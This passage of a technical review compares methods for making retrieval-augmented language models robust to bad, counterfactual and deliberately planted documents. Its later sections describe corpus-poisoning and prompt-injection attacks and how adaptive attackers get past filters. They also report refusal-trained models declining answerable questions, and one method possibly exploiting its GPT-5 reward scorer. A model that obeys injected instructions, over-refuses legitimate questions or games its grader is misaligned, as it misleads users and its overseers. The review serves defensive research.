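For this model, SKR is hardly better than switching off the search. Corrective RAG loses much less at 30% noise, but it gains so little at 100% that its break-even share is the highest of the four. Chain-of-Note is better than plain RAG as long as fewer than about half of the questions have 100% noise.

The break-even share is lower for models that know more, because they lose less by skipping the search. For SKR it is 45% with Llama-3.1-70B and 35% with DeepSeek-R1, but 82% with Qwen-2.5-7B. The share also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and a refusal scores 0, the share for Llama-3.1-8B falls from 66% to about 58%. The 58% is approximate because correctness includes partial credit.

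AstuteRAG does better on this measure in Tu and colleagues' test. It loses 6.2 points on the original search results and gains 9.7 when every document is defective, so it breaks even when 39% of questions have only defective documents. The 39% and 66% figures are not directly comparable because the tests differ in model, scoring and documents.

Complete retrieval failure can be common in practice. In the ARMOR paper, Wang and colleagues found that 17% of the top three results for HotpotQA were gold documents. That is about 0.51 per question, so at least 49% of the questions had no gold document in the top three. By the same reasoning, at least 34% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and at least 61% of MuSiQue questions had none.

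Those shares are close to some of the break-even points, yet SKR did badly on the same datasets with ordinary retrieval. With Qwen-3-1.7B, SKR averaged 20.7%, compared with 38.9% for plain RAG and 21.9% for closed-book answering. This small model knows few of the answers without retrieved documents. Ordinary search failures are also milder than the ones planted in Magic Mushroom, which include many counterfactual documents.

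The kind of noise can also change which defence does best. Zhang and colleagues tested two mixtures with 70% noise. With Llama-3.1-8B, Corrective RAG did best when 30% of the documents were counterfactual, scoring 54.8% to plain RAG's 46.8%. When only 10% were counterfactual, it scored 65.1% to plain RAG's 75.2%. Its success with false documents is surprising because it grades documents for relevance rather than accuracy. The researchers set thresholds for all three of its actions, including web search, so outside documents may have helped.

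When 40% of the documents were counterfactual and only 20% were gold, Chain-of-Note scored 35.9% with Llama-3.1-8B, well below plain RAG's 47.5%. With Qwen-2.5-7B, however, it beat plain RAG on the same mixture, 41.4% to 33.6%.

The effect of taking notes also varies between larger models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 3 to 15 points higher with notes at every noise ratio. DeepSeek-V3 scored lower with them at every ratio from 10% to 90%. Anyone recommending Chain-of-Note should therefore specify the model as well as the documents.

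### ARMOR on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

ARMOR combines supervised training and reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues tested it on ordinary retrieval without planted documents. Their strongest rival by most scores is IRCoT, a prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching. They also include two methods that use reinforcement learning, RAG-RL and Search-R1. These are the correctness scores for Qwen-3-1.7B, in percent:

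| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 37.7 | 3.7 | 24.2 |
| Plain RAG | 47.6 | 24.0 | 45.1 |
| Chain-of-Note | 63.6 | 29.3 | 54.5 |
| IRCoT | 50.6 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| RAG-RL | 49.7 | 29.7 | 48.3 |
| Search-R1 | 41.6 | 10.7 | 28.3 |
| ARMOR, supervised warm-up only | 70.4 | 38.7 | 47.5 |
| ARMOR | 79.1 | 54.7 | 57.7 |

Correctness is the safest score to use here, since one of ARMOR's EM scores on HotpotQA is impossibly higher than its F1.

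ARMOR was trained on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue but not on HotpotQA. It beat IRCoT by 28.6 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 22.7 on MuSiQue, but by only 2.3 on HotpotQA. With 500 HotpotQA questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the HotpotQA lead could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues describe IRCoT as the strongest baseline and put ARMOR's average relative improvement over it at 38.8%, which equals 17.9 points. Chain-of-Note, however, has the highest average correctness of the baselines, and ARMOR's improvement over it is 14.7 points, or 30%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, ARMOR leads IRCoT by 28.6 points but Chain-of-Note by only 15.5.

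Other models also show the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Across the five models in the paper, ARMOR beats the best rival by 9 to 23 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, but on HotpotQA it ranges from 7 points ahead to slightly behind.

The supervised warm-up explains much of the difference. It raised Qwen-3-1.7B's score 22.8 points above plain RAG on 2WikiMultihopQA but only 2.5 points on HotpotQA, and it left the other four models below plain RAG on HotpotQA. For Qwen-3-1.7B, reinforcement learning then added 8.7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 10.2 on HotpotQA. So the warm-up seems to teach habits that suit the training datasets, while reinforcement learning improves skills that carry over to new questions.

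ARMOR also works from different documents than its rivals, because it splits each question into sub-questions and can search for each one, whereas plain RAG searches once. On its two training datasets, searching with sub-questions instead of the original questions raises the share of gold documents, from 21.9% to 25.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 12.9% to 16.7% on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA the share falls from 17.1% to 13.3%. Some of ARMOR's advantage on its training datasets may therefore come from better searching instead of greater resistance to bad documents. IRCoT's search process is closer to ARMOR's than plain RAG's is, because IRCoT can search up to four times.

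ARMOR began reinforcement learning after its supervised warm-up, while the two other methods that use reinforcement learning, RAG-RL and Search-R1, began from the original models. Wang and colleagues explain that the warm-up teaches ARMOR's answer format, and that training the other methods from there would create conflicting goals and collapse. That is a good reason not to share the warm-up, but they could have given each rival a supervised warm-up in its own format. Without one, the comparison can't separate the effect of ARMOR's reinforcement learning from that of its extra supervised training.

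GPT-5 both provides the reward for ARMOR's answers in training and scores correctness in the test, so ARMOR could have learned to exploit biases in GPT-5's scoring. F1 doesn't depend on GPT-5 and gives a similar result, with ARMOR ahead of IRCoT by 30.4 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2.9 on HotpotQA, so such biases probably explain little of the difference.

Wang and colleagues did not test any of the simpler supervised defences, such as RbFT or RAAT, so their results don't show whether ARMOR's more complicated training does better than ordinary supervised training on bad documents.

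## Does the advantage of fine-tuning last with stronger models and new conditions?

Fine-tuning on retrieved documents still improves newer models, but elaborate training methods lose most of their advantage over simple ones. Much of the gain also disappears on datasets outside the training data, and the training can damage abilities that robustness tests don't measure.

### Elaborate and simple training

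In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained two older models and their successors in up to eight ways. They tested the models on four sets of factual questions (HotpotQA, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions), using ordinary search results with five documents per question.

Six of the methods differ only in the document that accompanies each training question. The other two change the loss. One is RAAT, and the other is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which computes the loss under several retrieval conditions and penalises differences between them:

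L = sum of the losses + β × variance of the losses

The four losses in the earlier RAAT example (0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4) have a sum of 3.2 and a variance of 0.155. RAAT uses only the largest and smallest losses, while IRM uses all four.

These are the average EM scores, in percent:

| Training document or method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.21 | 34.78 | 29.98 | 32.96 |
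| Gold, dropping questions without one | 35.62 | 41.36 | 36.23 | 38.36 |
| Gold, or top-ranked if there is none | 39.34 | 46.01 | 38.68 | 40.75 |
| Top-ranked | 41.66 | 49.15 | 39.33 | 41.16 |
| Random pick from the search results | 41.07 | 48.30 | 39.40 | 40.72 |
| Retrieved for another question | 39.82 | 45.87 | 38.27 | 39.72 |
| RetRobust's mixture | 40.74 | 47.82 | 40.04 | 41.30 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 | not tested | not tested |
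| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 | 37.73 | 40.56 |

IRM clearly performs best on Llama-2-7B. On Llama-3-8B, however, training on either the retriever's top-ranked document or a random document from the search results beats all three elaborate methods.

Ding and colleagues summarise the trend with Δ, the percentage by which the best strategy beats the worst, and treat it as the benefit of sophisticated training. But the best strategy can be a simple one, so Δ measures how much the choice of strategy matters. They also calculate it inconsistently, leaving the weakest method out of the average for Llama-3-8B but including it in the averages for the Qwen models. The spread calculated from the scores of all the methods falls from 11.1 to 7.8 points between the Llama models and from 3.8 to 2.9 between the Qwen models.

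The best elaborate method's lead over the best simple one is a more direct measure. It is 5.1 points on Llama-2-7B, −1.3 on Llama-3-8B, 0.6 on Qwen1.5 and 0.1 on Qwen2.5. Even the 5.1-point lead is uncertain, because WebQuestions has only 278 test questions but counts for a quarter of the average. Without WebQuestions, IRM's lead is 2.7 points.

The result is therefore evidence only against complicated training, since every method in the table beats the untuned model on average, by 5 to 8 points on Qwen2.5 and 7 to 14 on Llama-3-8B. The main exception is TriviaQA, where four of the eight methods left Llama-3-8B below its untuned score of 58.80%, including RAAT, which lowered it by 4.4 points.

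Ding and colleagues suggest that confidence is already a better guide to correctness in newer models. On HotpotQA, untuned Llama-2-7B was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, as measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words. Untuned Llama-3-8B was 6.2 points more confident in its right answers. Training it on random search results widened that gap to 12.8 points, so the newer model still benefited from fine-tuning.

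None of these tests included planted documents. RAAT is partly meant to resist false passages, which are probably rare in Wikipedia search results. It could therefore still be worth using where false passages are common.

### Larger models, and what they forget

Ding and colleagues also compared four choices of training document on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They conclude that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer do better when trained on gold documents, while larger models do better when trained on random search results.

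The first half of this claim is clear only for the smallest model, which scored 19.3% on Natural Questions with gold documents and 16.3% with random ones. At 3 billion parameters the difference was 0.7 points, and on HotpotQA there was no difference. The second half does not hold for Llama-3-70B, where random search results were the worst of the four choices on both datasets. The choice also does not matter steadily less as models grow, since the spread on Natural Questions was 0.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 2.3 points for Llama-3-70B.

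This comparison includes no untuned models, so it can't show whether training still helps at 70 billion parameters. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfAug*, do make that comparison. They tuned models of five sizes on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark unrelated to Corrective RAG. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, so the average is the share right minus the share wrong. They also ran IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. Both scores are in percent:

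| Parameters | CRAG, untuned | CRAG, tuned | IFEval, untuned | IFEval, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −46.8 | 6.4 | 61.4 | 49.5 |
| 7 billion | −13.1 | 8.8 | 71.9 | 48.8 |
| 14 billion | −26.3 | 14.3 | 79.7 | 45.8 |
| 32 billion | −40.9 | 18.0 | 77.5 | 60.8 |
| 72 billion | −20.3 | 19.9 | 83.7 | 52.9 |

Every untuned model was wrong more often than right, and would have scored higher by declining every question. Tuning helped at every model size, including 72 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues say that tuned models gain by handling questions better when the documents don't properly support an answer. Much of the gain may therefore come from declining more often.

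The gain also depends on training for this benchmark. Tuning Llama-3-8B on a different dataset, RAG-Instruct, lowered its CRAG score from −8.2 to −22.5.

Fine-tuning also made the models much worse at following instructions, with a loss of up to 34 points at 14 billion parameters. It affected knowledge much less. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 74.2% to 73.7%. These figures are for LoRA, the low-rank technique that RbFT also uses. Tuning all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly more damage.

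The damage varies with the model and the length of the documents. Llama-3-8B lost only 5 points on IFEval after tuning on CRAG. In a separate test, lengthening the training prompts from about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens lowered the tuned model's IFEval score from 58.2% to 50.3%. RbFT may do less harm because its prompts, with five 100-word passages, are much shorter.

SelfAug reduces the damage by keeping the tuned model close to the original. As a model reads a prompt, it predicts each next token, and SelfAug penalises changes in those predictions:

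loss = loss on the answer + α × divergence from the original model's predictions on the prompt

With α usually set to 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter model recovered 13 of the 23 points it had lost on IFEval, and its CRAG score rose slightly. The 72-billion-parameter model recovered only 10 of its 31 lost points.

### New datasets and domains

Training on one dataset helps much less on another. Ding and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA alone, using the top-ranked document for each question, and then tested it on the other three datasets. Training on each dataset separately gives the last column (EM, in percent):

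| Test dataset | Untuned | Trained on HotpotQA | Trained on the test's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.0 | 34.3 | 44.4 |
| WebQuestions | 27.0 | 30.2 | 54.7 |
| TriviaQA | 58.8 | 62.2 | 60.8 |

The average gain is 14.7 points when the training and test questions come from the same dataset and 3.6 when they don't. Under F1, which penalises differences in wording less, the gains are 11.8 and 5.7 points. A model therefore learns, in part, the exact form of a dataset's answers. ARMOR's lead also shrank on HotpotQA, the only dataset it wasn't trained on.

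Fine-tuning can even make a model worse at RAG in another field. After Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, its score fell from 66.8% to 59.7% on biomedical questions and from 66.1% to 51.6% on financial ones. Llama-3-8B improved on both after the same training, and tuning Qwen on RAG-Instruct left both scores almost unchanged. The effect evidently depends on the combination of model and training set, so an operator would have to test each combination.

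### Training on documents that don't help

A model needs practice with documents that lack the answer. *TriageRAG* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) shows this in fields with no ready-made training questions, where the model writes its own from a collection of passages. An earlier method, SimRAG, keeps a question only if the retriever finds the passage it came from, so the training documents always contain the answer.

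TriageRAG keeps the other questions too. It tests the model on each question four times without documents and four times with them, then sorts the questions into four groups:

- **Known:** the model usually answers correctly without documents.
- **Solved:** it needs the documents and uses them correctly.
- **Context failure:** the answer is in the documents, but the model often misses it.
- **Retrieval failure:** the model doesn't reliably know the answer and the documents don't contain it.

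For retrieval failures, the model sees the unhelpful documents and trains on the correct answer anyway. These are the accuracy scores for Qwen3-4B, in percent:

| Method | Computer science | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, untuned | 68.0 | 87.4 | 52.3 |
| Plain RAG, untuned | 63.6 | 85.3 | 61.7 |
| SimRAG | 61.8 | 85.7 | 63.7 |
| Random selection of questions | 67.6 | 87.5 | 64.2 |
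| TriageRAG | 68.2 | 87.6 | 64.8 |
| TriageRAG, with gold documents added to retrieval failures | 61.9 | 84.3 | 63.7 |

In computer science, retrieval hurt the untuned model's performance, and SimRAG's training didn't fix this. TriageRAG's training did, but only when it included unhelpful documents. Adding the gold document to those prompts removed the whole benefit. The result held when Varshney and Yadav repeated the training with different random seeds.

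The elaborate sorting contributed little. Picking questions at random, without SimRAG's filter, scored within a point of TriageRAG in all three fields, although TriageRAG led by about 2 points on the larger Qwen3-8B. Similarly, in one of Ding and colleagues' tests with three training documents per question, random search results beat gold documents by 1.5 points or more on both Llama models.

The small collection is a likelier cause of the damage in computer science than the one Varshney and Yadav give, a retriever that often misses. The collection has just 6,237 computer-science passages and may not cover many of the exam questions. The retriever found the evidence for 89% of the model's own computer-science questions and only 53% of the medical ones, yet retrieval helped most in medicine. In computer science, TriageRAG also did no better than the untuned model without documents, so switching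 off the search would have worked equally well.

RAAT shows a similar weakness, since its training prompts always include a gold document. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie et al., 2025) tested it on questions that the untuned Llama-2-7B could answer from memory but for which the search had found nothing useful. With the retrieved documents in the prompt, the untuned model answered 85.8% of these correctly and the RAAT version 76.3%. This comparison covers only about 220 questions, but the difference is large. RetRobust, which does train on unhelpful documents, raised the corresponding score for Llama-2-13B from 82.1% to 90.0%.

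Training on one kind of retrieval defect also protects only partly against another. In Fang and colleagues' tests, training on RetRobust's mixture, which contains no false passages, protected models against such passages much less than training that included them.

There is less evidence on new retrievers, because Ding and colleagues used the same retriever in training and testing. Varshney and Yadav switched one tuned medical model to a retriever that turned out to be worse. The model's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 61.8% on PubMedQA, but only from 62.1% to 60.6% on medical exam questions. PubMedQA's questions are about particular research abstracts, and training can't replace evidence that the retriever fails to find. Varshney and Yadav didn't run an untuned model with the worse retriever, so their test doesn't show whether tuning reduced the drop.

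### Does tuning make models refuse less?

RbFT and TriageRAG both train a model to answer even when the documents are useless, which could teach it to guess. Sun and colleagues tested for this in models tuned with RAAT and RetRobust. When neither the documents nor the model's memory held the answer, the tuned models never declined to answer, even when prompted to. The untuned models never declined either, so the training didn't teach refusal, but the test can't show whether it would make a model that already refuses stop refusing.

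Divide-Then-Align adds the missing lesson. It shows the model pairs of responses and trains it to prefer one of them. If neither source holds the answer, the preferred response is "I don't know", even over the correct answer, because a correct answer there would be a lucky guess. For Llama-2-7B, the published rates imply these shares of all questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
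| RAAT | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0% |
| RAAT, then Divide-Then-Align | 41.9% | 22.1% | 36.0% |

Refusing some questions reduced the model's right answers by 4 points and its wrong answers by 32 points, which is worthwhile for most uses. The model still refused too often, since it could have answered more than a third of the questions it refused. When Sun and colleagues removed the "I don't know" examples from the training data, the model stopped refusing altogether.

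*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses a similar method, training the model to refuse whenever the answer lies outside the system's knowledge.

Refusal training can also make models refuse answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked about features of the video game *Minecraft*, some of which were added after the date of the documents. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with Trust-Align raised its correct refusals from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The test is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align because the method teaches models to answer only from documents, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory.

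A second method, Abstain-R1, refused correctly 87.7% of the time and attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions. Most of the improvement in refusals came from its prompt rather than its training. With the same prompt, the model it was trained from refused correctly 75.7% of the time and attempted 75.9% of the answerable questions.

Stronger models don't reliably solve the problem. Across 27 models, Thakur and colleagues found that larger models answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer models were better at declining questions they couldn't answer. Some recent models instead answered that the new feature didn't exist. If such denials count as refusals, the finding about newer models changes. Gemma 4 31B, with no special training for the task, refused correctly 83.3% of the time but attempted 95.7% of the answerable questions.

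### Is training still necessary?

One position is that training is needed because instructions can't stop a model from relying on its documents. GPT-5.2 still answered only about a third of questions correctly when told to ignore a plausible false passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports a similar failure in small untuned models, which should have declined to answer when one passage stated a false answer and the other four gave none. The RARE ranking by Zeng and colleagues, which identifies documents as the weakest point, adds little here because it compares kinds of problem within each model, not larger models with smaller ones.

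Existing results do not establish that stronger models make this training unnecessary. Ding and colleagues show only that simple training has caught up with complicated training. Cao and colleagues measured fairly high robustness in large untuned models, but they used ordinary retrieval, which returns few convincing falsehoods when the collection is good.

For a small model that will answer one known type of question, the evidence favours simple training on real search results, including some without the answer. For the strongest models there is little evidence either way, as the sizes tested show:

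| Comparison | Parameters |
|---|---|
| RbFT against prompting and filtering | 3 billion |
| RAAT or IRM against simple training | 7 to 8 billion |
| Training with and without unhelpful documents, in TriageRAG | 4 billion |
| Training to refuse | 3 to 13 billion |
| Choice of training document | 0.5 to 72 billion |
| Ordinary RAG tuning against none, in SelfAug | 3 to 72 billion |

The two comparisons that include models of up to 72 billion parameters don't measure resistance to false documents separately. A single false document caused large drops in performance in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but these were untuned search agents, and the training studies don't include models of that class.

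## Do these defences hold when someone plants the documents on purpose?

Defences designed to resist attacks work fairly well when an attacker has planted only one or two of the retrieved documents. General defences such as InstructRAG and AstuteRAG are much less dependable, especially on small models. There seem to be no published attack tests of fine-tuned defences such as RbFT.

### How an attack differs from bad luck

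An ordinary search returns false documents by accident, whereas an attacker writes one for a particular question so that the retriever will rank it highly and the generator will base its answer on it. Attack tests mostly use two kinds of document. In corpus poisoning, the document states a false answer as fact, like the counterfactual documents in ordinary benchmarks. In prompt injection, it contains instructions that the model may follow instead of answering the user.

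An attacker doesn't need to plant many documents. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five passages per question, and later attacks that need only one.

A benchmark tests every defence with the same false passages, but an attacker who knows how a filter works can write documents to get past it. A convincing test therefore includes adaptive attacks, which are written to beat the specific defence being tested.

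### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked questions that get the attacker's chosen answer. A system can achieve a low ASR by answering nothing, so *PRA-RAG* (2026) defines the goal as the lowest ASR that keeps accuracy above a chosen minimum. Accuracy on untouched documents also matters, because most questions in a working system are probably not under attack.

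A defence can have a low ASR and still answer few questions correctly, as a test in the RADAR paper shows. Chen and colleagues placed one prompt injection at the top of ten documents and asked DeepSeek questions from RealtimeQA, a set of news questions. Plain RAG gave the right answer 25% of the time and the attacker's answer 74% of the time. AstuteRAG gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time, but its accuracy was also 25%. Without an attack, its accuracy was 35%, compared with 75% for plain RAG. Someone worried about hidden advertising might still prefer AstuteRAG here, but it would not give them more correct answers.

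### General defences under prompt injection

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tested several defences with one injected document among ten, ranked either first or last. These are the accuracy scores on 500 questions from Natural Questions, in percent:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, no attack | First | Last | GPT-4o-mini, no attack | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 58.4 | 37.4 | 9.6 | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
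| InstructRAG | 60.2 | 13.8 | 24.2 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 38.8 |
| AstuteRAG | 62.2 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| RobustRAG | 51.4 | 50.4 | 52.2 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 60.2 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

A single injected document in ten, a noise ratio of only 0.1, could lower plain RAG's score by almost 50 points. When Llama was the model and the injected document came first, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG did even worse than plain RAG. Shen and colleagues conclude that neither method withstands simple prompt injection.

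That conclusion is too broad for AstuteRAG, which lost at most 3.6 points with GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model may still be able to compare sources, as AstuteRAG requires, when the prompt contains an injection. InstructRAG, however, lost 16 points with the same model when the injected document came last. Shen and colleagues tested only the version of InstructRAG that puts examples in the prompt, so the fine-tuned version might do better.

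The strength of the injection also matters. In the RAGSentinel paper, Quan and colleagues found that an injection left AstuteRAG's accuracy unchanged at 69% with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions. In Shen and colleagues' test with a Mistral-7B model, AstuteRAG fell from 56.2% to as low as 36.4%. But plain RAG fell only to 58% in Quan and colleagues' test, compared with 13.6% in Shen and colleagues', so Quan and colleagues' injections were probably much weaker.

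InstructRAG and AstuteRAG both help a little against false statements. In one poisoning attack tested in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), plain RAG scored 27%, while InstructRAG and AstuteRAG each scored 39%. RobustRAG scored 43%, and TrustRAG, which was designed to resist attacks, scored 68%.

### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set of documents that agree

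ReliabilityRAG starts like RobustRAG, by having the model answer from each document separately. But it uses those answers only to choose documents, which the generator then reads together. Take the earlier Pink Floyd example, in which documents 1 and 2 name the right album, document 3 doesn't mention the song, and documents 4 and 5 name the wrong album:

1. The model answers from each document alone. Document 3 produces "I don't know", so the system drops it.
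2. A small language model trained to recognise contradictions compares every pair of answers. It should find four contradictions: 1 with 4, 1 with 5, 2 with 4 and 2 with 5.
3. The system looks for the largest set of documents with no contradictions. Here {1, 2} and {4, 5} tie.
4. It breaks the tie in favour of the higher-ranked documents, so the generator reads documents 1 and 2.

Ranking breaks a tie that RobustRAG could not. Shen and colleagues argue that decades of work on search engines have made their top positions hard to manipulate. But if the false documents ranked first and second, the same rule would choose them. With a third true document, the true answer would win the vote whatever the ranking.

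ReliabilityRAG loses less information than RobustRAG because its generator reads whole documents, whereas RobustRAG answers from keywords. When the two methods were used to write biographies with Llama-3.2-3B, a judge model gave ReliabilityRAG 73 out of 100 and RobustRAG 56. Both methods could still struggle with questions that require combining facts from several documents, which the tests don't focus on.

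### What ReliabilityRAG's guarantee requires

If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, ReliabilityRAG selects exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority. If k′ of the k documents are corrupted, the honest ones form a consistent set of size k − k′. Any consistent set that includes a corrupted document must leave out every honest one, so it has at most k′ members. The honest set is therefore larger whenever k′ < k/2.

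With an imperfect checker, the guarantee holds only if at most one document in five is corrupted. The chance of selecting a corrupted document shrinks exponentially as k grows, provided that the checker's error rates are low enough. With 20 documents, 4 of them corrupted, and a typical choice of the theorem's constants, the theorem allows the checker to report a false contradiction between two uncorrupted documents less than 1.6% of the time and to miss a real contradiction up to about a quarter of the time. The chosen checker may not meet these limits, since it is about 91% accurate on an ordinary test and 70% accurate on deliberately hard examples.

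Shen and colleagues also simulated less accurate checkers, and corrupted documents rarely got through until they made up about a third of the total. But both the proof and the simulation assume that the checker's errors are independent. If several uncorrupted documents give the same answer, a false answer that gets past the checker once will probably get past it every time.

Like RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG doesn't count unhelpful documents towards the majority. In the paper's search results, 19% to 31% of documents contained the correct answer word for word, so two planted documents among ten could match the useful ones in number. For tests with several attacked documents, the researchers replaced the unhelpful documents with rephrased versions of helpful ones. Under those favourable conditions, with four of ten documents attacked, ReliabilityRAG scored about 52% on RealtimeQA and RobustRAG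 about 26%.

The researchers also tried an adaptive attack on the contradiction checker in a version of ReliabilityRAG that samples from 50 documents. When the planted document ranked first, it got past the contradiction checker on 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary injection, but accuracy did not fall. The change that helped the document pass also made it less misleading. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack, and the researchers say others deserve testing.

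### RADAR: weighing agreement and remembering answers

RADAR also selects documents by comparing their separate answers. Instead of making a yes-or-no decision about each contradiction, it gives every document a score for keeping it, S, and a score for dropping it, F. S is high if the document ranks well and agrees with the others, and F is high if it contradicts documents that many others support. RADAR then chooses the selection with the lowest total cost:

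cost = sum of S over dropped documents + sum of F over kept documents + agreement between each kept and dropped pair

Suppose documents 1 to 3 name the right album and documents 4 and 5 name the wrong one. Documents in the same group agree perfectly, and the two groups contradict each other completely. Under the paper's formulas, keeping only the three true documents gives a penalty of 0, dropping everything gives about 1.2, and keeping everything gives 2. Min-cut, a standard algorithm for dividing networks, finds the selection with the lowest penalty without trying them all.

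For questions whose answers change over time, RADAR adds its previous answer as if it were another document. It trusts that answer less when new documents stop supporting it. If support was 0.8 last time and is 0.3 now, the updated belief is:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

This makes it harder for one burst of false documents to overturn a well-supported answer, but it may also delay updates when the facts really change.

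On RealtimeQA with ten documents, RADAR was hardly better than ReliabilityRAG. Both scored 69% with an injection in first place, with an ASR of 11% for RADAR and 15% for ReliabilityRAG. The gap was wider on 500 questions with changing answers. When the other methods received all earlier documents along with the new ones, an injection in first place left these results, in percent:

| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | ASR |
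|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 70.8 | 12.4 | 87.0 |
| RobustRAG | 67.5 | 61.3 | 18.6 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70.6 | 53.6 | 42.7 |
| RADAR | 74.0 | 63.6 | 17.9 |

The other methods were not designed for answers that change over time, and old documents can mislead them even without an attacker. RADAR's lead over RobustRAG under attack is only 2.3 points. In a second version of the test, the other methods received just their previous answer. InstructRAG then scored 83.1% without an attack, 9 points more than RADAR, but fell to 57.4% with the injection.

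### TrustRAG and RAGSentinel: finding the odd documents out

*TrustRAG* (2025) relies on the similarity between documents that one attacker writes for the same question. It turns each document into a vector and divides the vectors into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. If one group is suspiciously dense, TrustRAG removes it. A single false document can't form a dense group, so a second stage compares the remaining documents with the model's own knowledge. Shen and colleagues object that an attacker would try to make false documents resemble honest ones, in which case they would not form a separate group.

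RAGSentinel looks for documents that differ from the majority. A separate model reads the question alone and then with each document, and the system records how each document changes the model's internal state. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. Then it finds a central point that a minority of outliers can't move far and drops the documents furthest from that point, keeping at most half of the original set.

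Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every false document if false documents are a minority and lie far enough from the honest ones. The proof depends heavily on the second condition, and they don't claim that every false document meets it. RAGSentinel could also reject a correct document if most of the others contradict it.

They tested both methods with one poisoned document among ten. These are averages over 100 questions from each of three datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

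| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 80.0 | 53.0 | 40.3 |
| InstructRAG | 84.0 | 63.3 | 32.7 |
| AstuteRAG | 79.3 | 74.0 | 15.7 |
| RobustRAG | 67.0 | 70.7 | 11.7 |
| TrustRAG | 80.3 | 78.7 | 12.0 |
| RAGSentinel | 68.0 | 66.3 | 4.7 |

RAGSentinel has the lowest ASR, but it lowers accuracy by 12 points when nobody is attacking. Discarding half the documents is a likely cause. The loss was 2 to 4 points on the other two models. TrustRAG gives more right answers with or without an attack, so RAGSentinel is the better choice only if adopting the attacker's answer is much worse than other errors. The test uses only one false document, so it is also weak evidence about how well TrustRAG's clustering works.

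RAGSentinel did well against adaptive attacks, which raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to 11%. These attackers knew the method but had no access to the separate model. When five of ten documents were poisoned, which breaks the condition that most documents are clean, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31%.

### Filters that recognise the test

RbFT's test used the same kinds of defect as its training, and attack research has a similar problem. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the Reddit dataset of the same name, describes a defence with two layers. The first is a retriever trained on documents that a language model has rewritten, so that it ranks false documents lower. The second is a filter that removes one document at a time, checks how much the answer and the model's uncertainty change, and discards the document with the largest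 effect.

With the filter, the ASR was 0.000 in every completed test on Natural Questions. But the false documents came from the same three types of rewrite that Kumar and colleagues used to train the retriever. They say they still need to test the filter on standard attacks from other researchers. The attacks were also weak, since their ASR was at most about 10% before any defence. Each test had between 33 and 190 questions open to attack, so zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% in the smallest test and 1.6% in the largest. The main results include ASR and two measures of retrieval, but not answer accuracy.

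The filter has a weakness that these tests could not reveal, because they used at most one false document per question. In the Pink Floyd example, documents 4 and 5 support the same false answer. If the model gives that answer, removing either document leaves the other to support it, so the answer may not change and neither document looks suspicious. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave testing it to future work.

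A third defence called RAGuard shows how a filter can learn the wrong signal. The filter, described in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), flags passages whose wording is unusually unpredictable, changes character halfway through, or matches the question too closely. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the filter and tested it on published attack passages. It missed 19% of them. When they removed one surface cue unrelated to truth, the retriever still found 93% of the passages, but the filter missed 76%.

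The same audit covered 21 published evaluations of defences. In at least 13 of them, the false passages had a cue of this kind, such as a copied question or unusual repetition. TrustRAG's clustering stage caught every false document in a medical test, but missed 83% of them once they matched the clean documents in length.

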